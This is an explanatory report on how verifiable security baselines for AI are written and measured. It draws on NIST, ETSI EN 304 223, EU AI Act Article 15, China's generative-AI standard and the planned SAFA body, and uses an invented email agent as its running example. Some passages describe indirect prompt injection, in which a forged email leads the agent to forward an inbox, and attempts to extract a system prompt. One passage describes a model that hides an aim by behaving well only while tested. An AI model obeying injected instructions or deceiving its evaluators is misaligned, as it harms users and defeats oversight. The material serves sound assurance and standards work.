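# Verifiable security baselines for AI systems: how they are set and measured

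## What a security baseline is and when it can be verified

A security baseline for an AI system is a stated minimum of protection or behaviour that the system or its developer must meet. For example, a baseline might require an assistant to resist a particular kind of attack, or a developer to protect the files that hold a trained model from theft. Regulators, standards bodies and large customers write baselines to hold many different products to the same minimum. A baseline is verifiable when an independent party can repeat a stated test under comparable conditions and get a result that supports the claim that the baseline is met.

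The term "baseline" comes from information security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *control baseline* in its glossary as a predefined set of controls, meaning safeguards such as access rules and logging, that meets the protection needs of a group or organisation. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, written for US federal agencies, provides three security baselines as starting points, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. AI now has its own baselines, including *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from the European standards body ETSI. But a list of safeguards is often not enough for AI, because a language model with all of them in place may still follow instructions in a stranger's email. A baseline may therefore also have to set a required result, such as a maximum failure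 rate.

### Four subjects of a baseline

Many baselines concern robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving as required when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. Others concern controllability, which is how well people can observe, redirect, stop and take over a system, and how well it keeps to their instructions.

Baselines about capability set a capability threshold, a level of ability (at breaking into computer networks, say) at which a model must receive stronger safeguards. They rarely forbid an ability outright. Some baselines apply to the developer rather than the system, and require the developer to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

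Each subject needs its own evidence. The person carrying out the check, called the assessor, can attack a running system, order it to stop halfway through a task, or set it problems to solve. To find out whether a contractor could copy the weights onto a disk, the assessor has to inspect the developer's networks, staff permissions and buildings instead. A good result on one subject doesn't guarantee a good result on another, but a claim about one can depend on a claim about another. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test for misuse is reassuring only if the testers are better than real attackers at drawing out what the model can do. If the weights leak, attackers can draw out nearly as much as the testers can, so the leak weakens the claim about capability as well as the claim about theft.

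### From "shall be robust" to a requirement someone can check

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article itself gives no way to measure that level, but under it the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* includes both "robust" and "appropriate" in its list of unverifiable terms, along with "safe" and "adequate".

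Researchers are often no more exact. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for the security and safety of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. The researchers found no stated requirement on the agent's behaviour in 61% of them. Another 24% gave only a goal with its key word undefined, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Only seven of the 80 had rules that someone could check against a record of what the agent did. The researchers concede that telling a vague rule from a checkable one takes judgement, but a few disputed cases would still leave most of the benchmarks without checkable rules.

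The example here is an agent that handles a user's email, a language model with tools to read, search, draft and send messages. The product and its numbers are invented. One known threat to such an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent obeys them as if they came from the user. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the ETSI standard recognises this threat. To turn "the system shall be robust" into a requirement an assessor can check for this agent, an author has to fill six slots.

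A baseline should name the system and version it covers, as in "MailAgent 2.3, with the model snapshot of 1 September, system prompt 14 and the tools read, search, draft and send, shall be robust." (A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.) If it doesn't, the developer can test the bare model, or last month's model, and sell something else. The developer and the assessor may then both have correct results, but for different products.

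**Property.** A baseline needs to specify in what respect the agent must be robust, since a rude reply, a lost attachment and a leaked contract are all failures of some kind. For example, it could require that the agent send messages only to addresses that the user has approved. NASA's checklist prefers positive wording like this to "shall not", and here it helps because an assessor can compare each recipient with a list. If the property isn't specified, nobody can reliably infer it afterwards from the test data. Hong and colleagues tried to do that for existing benchmarks and found contradictions. One task in a sales benchmark required the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, while another required it to answer a nearly identical question.

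**Threat or conditions.** The requirement holds "when an incoming email carries instructions from an attacker who knows the system prompt and has seen the agent's earlier replies, but cannot log in to the account". Without this clause, the developer and the assessor can both test robustness and reach opposite results. The developer can send the agent misspelt and garbled mail, see no failures and report that the system is robust, while the assessor forges a note from the IT department and the agent forwards the inbox.

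**Test method.** The assessor sends 500 such emails, each to a freshly reset mailbox, and a script compares every recipient with the approved list. Writing "by test" here isn't enough. According to a presentation at the 2010 symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), engineers often treat naming a method as proof that a requirement is verifiable. AI testing leaves even more room for argument. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators have wide freedom in deciding what a higher score means and should justify their choice in writing. If this slot were left empty, the developer could count an attack as harmless because the agent mentioned the odd message to the user afterwards, and the assessor could count the same run as a breach.

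The pass mark is at most 5 successful attacks out of the 500. If 4 succeed, the system passes. Without a pass mark, the developer could report 99.2% resistance and the assessor four breaches, with no agreed way to decide whether the system passed. Requiring zero failures in a single run would settle little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an email that fails in one run can succeed in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends pass criteria stated as a share of runs, such as the system succeeding in at least 95% of them.

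The developer keeps the emails, complete tool-use logs, script and version identifiers for five years and gives assessors access to them. Otherwise, a second assessor would have only the result, "4 of 500", and could not check whether the script miscounted or the attacks were weak.

Put together, the requirement reads:

> MailAgent 2.3 (model snapshot of 1 September; system prompt 14; tools: read, search, draft, send) shall send messages only to addresses the user has approved. This applies even when an incoming email carries instructions from an attacker who knows the system prompt and has seen the agent's earlier replies but cannot log in to the account. An assessor shall send 500 such emails, each to a freshly reset mailbox, and a script shall compare every recipient with the approved list. The system passes if at most 5 of the 500 emails cause the agent to send a message to an unapproved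 address. The developer shall keep the emails, tool logs, script and version identifiers for five years and make them available to assessors.

NASA would split this into numbered clauses, each containing one thought. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), on software that AI agents write, instead lists six things each security requirement should name: an actor, a resource, an operation, a condition, an expected control and a duty to verify. Filling in every item matters more than which items are on the list. It also helps that MailAgent has only four tools. Hong and colleagues found checkable rules that apply across tasks in five benchmarks, all for agents with a fixed job, such as airline customer service. Nobody has an easy way to write such rules for a general assistant with a web browser and a command line.

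### Process, outcome and the wrong requirement

The MailAgent text contains two kinds of requirement. "At most 5 of 500" is an outcome requirement, because the system must reach a measured result. "Shall keep the logs" is a process requirement, because somebody must do or document something whatever the result.

Process requirements are easier to check and apply to almost any product, so they are attractive when a law is vague about levels. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to complying with the article from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A version of MailAgent that failed against 200 of the 500 attacks would get a "yes" as long as the report recorded those 200 failures. The "yes" supports only the claim that the developer tested the system, so an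 assessor would be wrong to read it as evidence that the system resists attack. Process requirements are still useful because the outcome test can't be repeated unless somebody kept the logs.

Passing an outcome requirement doesn't by itself show that a system suits its intended use, and engineers have separate terms for the two checks. Verification is confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, according to NIST's *verification* glossary entry, which takes the definition from the international standard ISO 9000. Validation, in NIST's *validation* entry, is the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of a specific intended use. The systems engineering reference SEBoK describes verification as checking whether the builders built the system right (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as checking whether they built the right system (*Validation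 (glossary)*).

MailAgent could pass verification and fail validation in several ways. An agent that never sends any mail would have a perfect score of 0 in 500 but be useless. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account already has an approved address, so the agent could send them the whole inbox without breaking the rule. The agent could also send the user's accountant a false payment instruction that an attacker dictated, because the rule restricts who receives a message but not what it says. Requiring the same version to complete, say, 95% of ordinary email tasks would address the first problem. Rerunning the 500 emails would not reveal the other two, so someone has to ask what the user was afraid of.

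### Why "it can" is easier than "it never"

"The system can do X" means that at least one input, in at least one setting, produces X. One clean demonstration proves this, and anyone who doubts it can run the demonstration again. "The system never does X" means that no input in any setting produces X. This claim covers every email that anyone could write, so a test of 500 emails checks only a sample.

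Verifying that a model lacks an ability is harder still, since it may fail because of how it was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having an ability (competence) from showing it (performance), and notes that a failure to perform does not imply a lack of competence. Barnett and Thiergart describe an example from 2024. On a benchmark of exploiting buffer overflows (a common memory flaw in software), GPT-4 Turbo at first solved 5% of the problems. Another team then gave the same model better surrounding software, and it solved 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Certifying after the first test that the model could not do this work would have been a mistake.

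Behavioural tests may not be able to verify claims about what a model is disposed to do, such as "it has no hidden aim". A model with such an aim might recognise the test and behave well until it ends, leaving the same record as a model without one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem. Under its assumptions, behavioural tests can certify a minimum for what a model is able to distinguish but never a maximum, and they cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

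There are two ways to make a claim of absence checkable. One is to replace "never", which an assessor cannot measure, with a limit they can measure, such as "at most 5 of 500 attacks of this kind succeed". The other is to enforce the rule in ordinary code instead of leaving the decision to the model. The send tool in MailAgent can itself refuse any address that is not on the approved list, so the assessor reads and tests a few lines of code instead of sampling the model's behaviour. The guarantee holds as long as every outgoing message passes through that code and the agent cannot edit the list.

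Hong and colleagues tested how far this second route goes. Across three benchmarks, ordinary program logic could enforce 74% of the requirements within the study's scope, and nearly all of those needed only simple checks. A language model generated the requirements for one benchmark, a medical records assistant, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a hospital would ask for. By comparison, moving from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20% in one benchmark. But program logic does little to enforce rules such as "do not make up information", and it can't address hidden aims.

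### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in a position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that lawmakers have begun to ask for claims of this difficult kind. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the step from evidence to claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, "MailAgent passed" is fragile for the first reason if the developer threw away the logs, and "MailAgent passed, so it is safe from attackers" is fragile for the second reason however good the logs are.

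Seth and Sankarapu then sort claims by the type of evidence that can support them. Behavioural evidence comes from observing what a model does, while mechanistic evidence comes from examining its internal computations. One source of mechanistic evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
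|---|---|---|
| Bounds on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The MailAgent requirement belongs in the top row. Mechanistic evidence is marked "needed" in the bottom rows, but Seth and Sankarapu consider those methods too immature to close the gap alone. One study they cite reported probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate, but it used more access to the model's internals than outside verifiers normally get.

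They call this difference in access the audit gap. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they estimate the level of access implied by the evidence it accepts. Their five-step scale starts with querying the model, followed by reading documentation, and its last two steps are full inspection of weights and training data and state-run verification. They compare this with the access that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Green means that verifiers can do the verification today, amber that special access arrangements could close the gap, and red that verifiers have no such access at scale. No instrument is green throughout. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework comes closest, because a test can settle most of its claims.

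Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the colours rest on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also apply their colouring rule less strictly than they state it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, on frontier developers, have the same access code in their inventory (behavioural tests plus documentation), yet one is amber and the other red. The difference must come from how they read the claims behind each law, and another reader could colour them the other way. Their table of claim types doesn't depend on any of this and is the more reliable part of the paper.

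They also limit the thesis, accepting that behavioural testing is often adequate for narrow capability bounds, demographic bias and robustness against specified conditions. They allow that part of the gap may be deliberate, since regulators in other fields often accept documented processes when complete verification is not feasible. They object to laws that accept documents but are worded to promise the absence of catastrophic risk.

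## How standards bodies write baselines

Lawmakers usually state a duty in general terms, as the EU did in Article 15 of its AI Act, and leave standards bodies to work out what a developer has to do. A standards body brings together companies, public agencies and researchers to agree on technical documents that others can follow. The wording of those documents determines how much an assessor can check later.

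### From draft to vote

ETSI's baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, took about eight months to go from first version to adoption. ETSI based it on the UK's Code of Practice on AI cyber security and a set of guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, according to Wired-Gov. ETSI's committee on securing AI published the first version as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies commented and voted on a revised draft under ETSI's approval procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard (EN) on the final day.

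Standards drafters spend much of their effort choosing verbs. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A developer can ignore every "should" in a standard and still claim to conform to it. ETSI doesn't allow "must" except in quotations. Drafters also label each clause as normative if conformity depends on it, or informative if it only explains.

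### How a standard gains force

A standard does not become mandatory when a committee adopts it, but EU law can give it legal force through the *presumption of conformity*. Bisconti and Galisai describe a process that starts when the European Commission issues a request listing the legal provisions that need supporting standards. A technical committee writes the text and adds an annex that matches each requirement to the legal provision it serves. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check these matches, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The adopted text becomes a *harmonised standard* once the EU's Official Journal cites it, and a provider that follows it can then claim to meet the corresponding part of the law.

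Suppose a company uses MailAgent, the invented email agent, to sort job applications. Employment is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, so Article 15 would apply whether or not there was a harmonised standard on robustness. If there was one, the provider could submit the test reports the standard requires, and an authority that still had doubts would have to explain what was missing. Otherwise, the provider would have to argue that its own choice of tests was adequate, and each assessor would have to judge an unfamiliar method.

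EN 304 223 is a European Standard but apparently not a harmonised one. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists "None" under directives and regulations, so following it would bring no presumption of conformity with Article 15, even though the standard and the article overlap. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standard. Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026.

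Buyers can require a standard even when no law does. Under EN 304 223, a company that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" make sure the provider also follows the standard. In an implementation guide, ETSI (2025) advises a company that builds a chatbot to ask its cloud and model suppliers for evidence of compliance. A large customer can write this into the contract, and a supplier with no evidence loses the sale. The evidence may still be thin, because if a supplier has no document about the standard, the guide allows a small organisation to read the supplier's general documentation, decide whether the supplier complies, and record the finding on a wiki page.

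Where no law requires a standard and no customer asks for it, adoption is voluntary. Companies may still follow one because it saves them from inventing a method, or because they expect someone to ask for it later.

### The main bodies

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three organisations that write European standards. CEN and CENELEC share an AI committee, JTC 21, which is responsible for writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request, M/593, in May 2023. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) counted 25 activities in progress in the committee's programme and 15 published standards, some of which are international standards adopted for Europe. The AI Act work was due by 30 April 2025, but by November 2025 the expected date had moved to early 2026.

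The international standards come mostly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the two largest global standards organisations. It wrote the common vocabulary for AI, which ETSI also refers to, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 on controllability. An agreement between the European and international bodies lets them develop a text in parallel, so that companies don't face different tests in Europe and elsewhere. But JTC 21 has to write the requirements itself for duties in the AI Act that have no international counterpart.

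In the United States, NIST is extending its existing security controls to AI by drafting *control overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue to particular uses, such as a single AI agent or several agents working together. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) tests the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and runs an initiative on standards for agents. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has gone further than the European committees in one respect, by including numerical pass marks in its standard for generative AI services.

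### What EN 304 223 requires

EN 304 223 is only 16 pages long. Its 13 principles cover five phases in the life of an AI system, and each principle contains several numbered provisions. Most principles name the parties they mainly apply to: Developers, who create or adapt a model or system; System Operators, who deploy it; and Data Custodians, who control the data. The following count groups the provisions by verb.

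| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | With only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
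| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All phases | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

The recommendations are concentrated in the areas where an assessor would look for evidence about behaviour. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a "shall", but four of the five on human responsibility, four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring are only recommendations. For example, System Operators have to log what the system does, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs.

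Some requirements are easy to check. Developers and System Operators "shall" publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and an assessor can look for it on their websites. Developers "shall" release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Two assessors who calculate the hash of the same file will get the same answer, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a developer has put "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights.

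Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest to an outcome requirement. Developers and System Operators must make sure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but the provision gives no test method or pass mark. Another provision has System Operators choose controls based on considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". ETSI warns elsewhere that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. The company that deploys a system therefore largely decides how well it has to withstand attacks.

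### The testing provisions in an assessor's hands

Suppose an accountancy firm buys MailAgent for its staff. In ETSI's terms, the vendor is the Developer and the firm is the System Operator. Principle 9, on testing and evaluation, applies to both.

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires the vendor to test whatever it releases "as part of a security assessment process". An assessor would ask for a test report that names the version and predates the release. Two assessors would agree on whether the report exists but could easily disagree on whether the tests were good enough, because the provision doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many, or what result is acceptable. A MailAgent that failed 200 of 500 attacks would meet the provision. ETSI's guide is a little more specific. For a chatbot that accepts PDF uploads, it suggests testing against a well-known list of ten leading risks for language model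 applications, paying particular attention to instructions hidden in the PDFs. The vendor of an email agent could reasonably conclude that it should test for instructions hidden in emails, but the guide isn't binding.

The firm must also test MailAgent before deploying it, "with support from Developers" (5.2.5-2). The evidence would be the firm's dated test records and perhaps its correspondence with the vendor. Assessors would agree on whether the testing came before the deployment, but they might disagree on what counts as support, which could be anything from a help page to a week of an engineer's time. They would also have no way to decide whether an afternoon of trial emails is enough testing.

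Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent testers but does not require them. An assessor could ask for a contract and for the testers' qualifications, but couldn't fail the vendor for having neither. "Independent" could mean an outside company or a separate team within the vendor. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require adversarial testing, but they ask only for teams "organizationally independent from development", which could include an in-house team. For chatbots, ETSI's guide recommends accredited outside testers. A small organisation that publishes an open model may instead recruit volunteers from its community.

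ETSI also recommends that the vendor share its findings with the firm (5.2.5-3), which an assessor can check by asking the firm what it received. The text again doesn't specify how much detail is enough, but an example in the guide shows what useful detail looks like. The developer of a fraud detector tells its operators that the detector rejects fewer disguised fraudulent payments when the customer has paid the payee before. MailAgent's vendor might similarly warn the firm that forged emails succeed more often when they appear to come from a known client.

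The last two provisions in the group call for developers to evaluate whether a model's outputs could let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4) or gain "unintended influence over the system" (5.2.5-4.1). Failed attempts can't prove that either danger is absent. One assessor might accept 50 failed attempts to extract MailAgent's system prompt as sufficient, and another might then succeed with a 51st method. Unintended influence is even harder to assess, because an assessor can only recognise it if the vendor has written down what influence users are meant to have.

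The standard and its guide can lead to opposite verdicts on a requirement under another principle. The standard requires anyone who plans to build on or deploy a released model to repeat its evaluations first (5.2.3-3), but the guide advises a chatbot company to consult outside evaluations *or* conduct its own tests. If MailAgent's vendor had only read the model maker's published results, an assessor who relied on the guide would pass it, and one who relied on the standard would fail it. The stricter assessor would be right, since the guide is informative (non-binding).

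In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, a companion document on how to assess conformity with EN 304 223. This document is the natural place to settle disagreements like those above, by listing the minimum tests and records for each provision. However, ETSI lists both TS 104 216 and the implementation guide as references "not required for conformance", so a developer could ignore them unless a contract or a law required them.

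A single audit soon goes out of date when a system keeps changing, so ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous conformity assessment. EN 304 223 only recommends new tests after a "major" update, and leaves open whether a new system prompt for MailAgent would count as one. Continuous assessment would detect the change, but someone still has to decide what result is acceptable. ETSI has also announced a report that applies EN 304 223 to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

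OWASP, the non-profit foundation behind the list of ten risks in ETSI's guide, instead writes each requirement in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) as a check that begins "Verify that". Each check has a level from 1 to 3, so a buyer can ask for more from a riskier system. For MailAgent, a check in this style might read "Verify that the send tool rejects any address that is not on the approved list." Two assessors who each try an unlisted address will get the same result. But a check worded this way can still lack a pass mark. A filter that missed half of all injected instructions would pass "Verify that a filter screens incoming emails for injected instructions."

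### Robustness under Article 15

Article 15 is harder to assess than most of EN 304 223 because it requires a quality without specifying the actions needed to achieve it. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of robustness and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article doesn't say how to measure robustness, so Tamponi and colleagues try to define it, and find that each attempt raises another question. For example, a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, but someone has to decide which changes count as small and which outputs matter. An international report on neural networks, which Europe has adopted, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which can't be tested. The report is also hard for outsiders to obtain because copyright restricts access to these standards,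 whereas anyone can download ETSI's for free.

They propose to split the question of robustness into which aspect of performance has to stay stable (*robustness of what*) and which disturbances the system has to withstand (*robustness to what*). If a company uses MailAgent to sort job applications, the aspect of performance could be the accuracy of its shortlist or its refusal to email strangers. The disturbances could be spelling mistakes, CVs in an unfamiliar format, or instructions to the model that applicants hide in white text. Testing the shortlist with misspelt CVs and testing the send tool with hidden instructions are both tests of robustness, but an assessor could learn nothing about one from the result of the other.

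The choice of metric also depends on the purpose. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, excluding some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through. A shop that wants to catch as many thieves as possible may accept false alarms. If a standard required the same metric for both systems, at least one would work less well.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the point with two published studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The studies tested for different risks, so passing one test would be little evidence that a model could pass the other. The first study looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples, where deliberate tampering with images is a plausible risk. Its researchers attacked the model in six ways, each at three strengths. The second looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, where the worry is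 that a model trained in one country will fail in another. Its researchers trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

The comparison supports their claim that one test can't serve every system. But both studies reported the same measure, AUROC, before and after the disturbance. (AUROC measures how well a classifier separates positive cases from negative ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) A general standard could therefore require every provider of such a classifier to report the drop in AUROC under a stated disturbance, even if it let specialists in each field set the permitted drop.

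JTC 21 planned to cover robustness in a broad trustworthiness framework and cybersecurity in a separate standard. Neither was complete in November 2025. EU lawmakers have since postponed one set of high-risk duties by sixteen months, to December 2027, and another by twelve months, to August 2028, which gives the committee more time.

The committee also has instructions that are hard to reconcile. In M/593, the Commission asks for "concrete, verifiable technical specifications", including testing procedures, and for standards that cover particular uses where relevant. But the Commission's own research centre recommends a few general requirements, with sector-specific additions only when strictly necessary, and still expects them to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They judge that the current and planned robustness standards,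 which focus on neural networks in general, appear insufficient to fulfil the request.

### Whether a standard should contain numbers

Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards should not set thresholds, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. AI is usually one component of a larger system, so the harm from an error depends on what people do with the output. In a similar example from ETSI's guide, a company rates the risk of indirect prompt injection as high when a chatbot helps with recruitment but low when it summarises internal documents.

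Their solution has two layers. A general standard would define families of tests and the records to keep, and separate *profiles* for each sector would set the numerical limits. A profile for hospital triage could set a minimum share of ill patients that the model must identify, and a profile for railways could use the same family of tests with different limits. Tamponi and colleagues want similar layers, plus a public collection of recommended methods that providers can add to as techniques change. The collection would keep the standard current, but it would also let a provider choose the method its system could pass most easily, unless the profile restricted the choice.

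One argument for numeric pass marks is that without them, assessors can agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts. The presumption of conformity makes this more serious, because if a harmonised standard contained only process requirements, a provider could document weak results, follow the standard and still be presumed to have met a legal duty about how the system performs. The provider could also decide what counts as acceptable after seeing its own results.

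The layered approach addresses much of this, but only for systems that belong to a sector. A general assistant like MailAgent may handle medical letters in the morning and invoices in the afternoon, and it is unclear which committee would write its profile. Tamponi and colleagues list general-purpose models among the systems that the robustness standards largely do not cover. Profiles also take time to write, and the general standards they would build on are already late.

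Differences in context are a good reason not to impose one number on every system, but each system can still have its own. A general standard could require each provider to declare its pass mark, the conditions and the number of trials before testing begins. Two assessors could then agree on whether MailAgent had met its declared limit of 5 successful attacks in 500, even if they thought the limit too generous. A sector profile, a regulator or a customer could set a stricter limit. Declared limits wouldn't make results comparable across products, but they would make "appropriate" a claim that someone can check.

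A measurement is only useful if different laboratories get similar results, and AI systems can give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, rather than as identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random settings to get a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in a controlled way, to imitate real use, and report how much the result changed. They also suggest that providers supply a ready-made test environment so that others can rerun the tests. With a limit of 5 successful attacks, MailAgent would pass at a laboratory that counted 4 and fail at one that counted 6, so the standard would have to specify whether that difference is within normal variation.

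### Standards for frontier models

Frontier models don't belong to any one sector, and in 2026 their developers began planning a standards body of their own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July the heads of three laboratories had each proposed a design for it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the US aviation regulator. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum modeled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a version of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Under his plan, industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model.

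OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA is still the model, but SAFA resembles it only partly, because a federal agency supervises FINRA and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it.

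李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also write the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, and specify how the laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This last task could help verification a lot, since many of those commitments have no measure attached. It would also give the laboratories a large say in how to measure their own commitments.

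The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concern in the industry that CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models. The planners had also not settled SAFA's membership. Meta, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, along with many developers of open models. Some critics quoted by 李 fear that SAFA's standards could become a barrier to such developers, who would have little part in writing them.

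The UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* in October 2026. It could become the basis for a standard, as an earlier British government document did for EN 304 223. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies have since signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

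Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards are in place.

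## Pass marks, sample sizes and error

China's security baseline sets numerical pass marks, which EN 304 223 lacks. GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It succeeds TC260-003, a technical document that the committee TC260 published in February 2024. The word *anquan* in the Chinese title means both "security" and "safety". CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

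### What the Chinese standard requires

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of these risks, so a grader has to make political as well as technical judgements.

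Providers have to check their training data before they test the model. They take a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting the data and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", they cannot use that source. They then filter all the remaining data.

To test the model's answers, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks about core values and discrimination and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other questions it should answer, on subjects such as history, gender, health and China's political system. A model that avoided all sensitive subjects would do well on the first of these banks but badly on the second. The provider updates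 all three banks at least once a month.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not stated | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each data type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each data type | At least 98% acceptable |
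| Model answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
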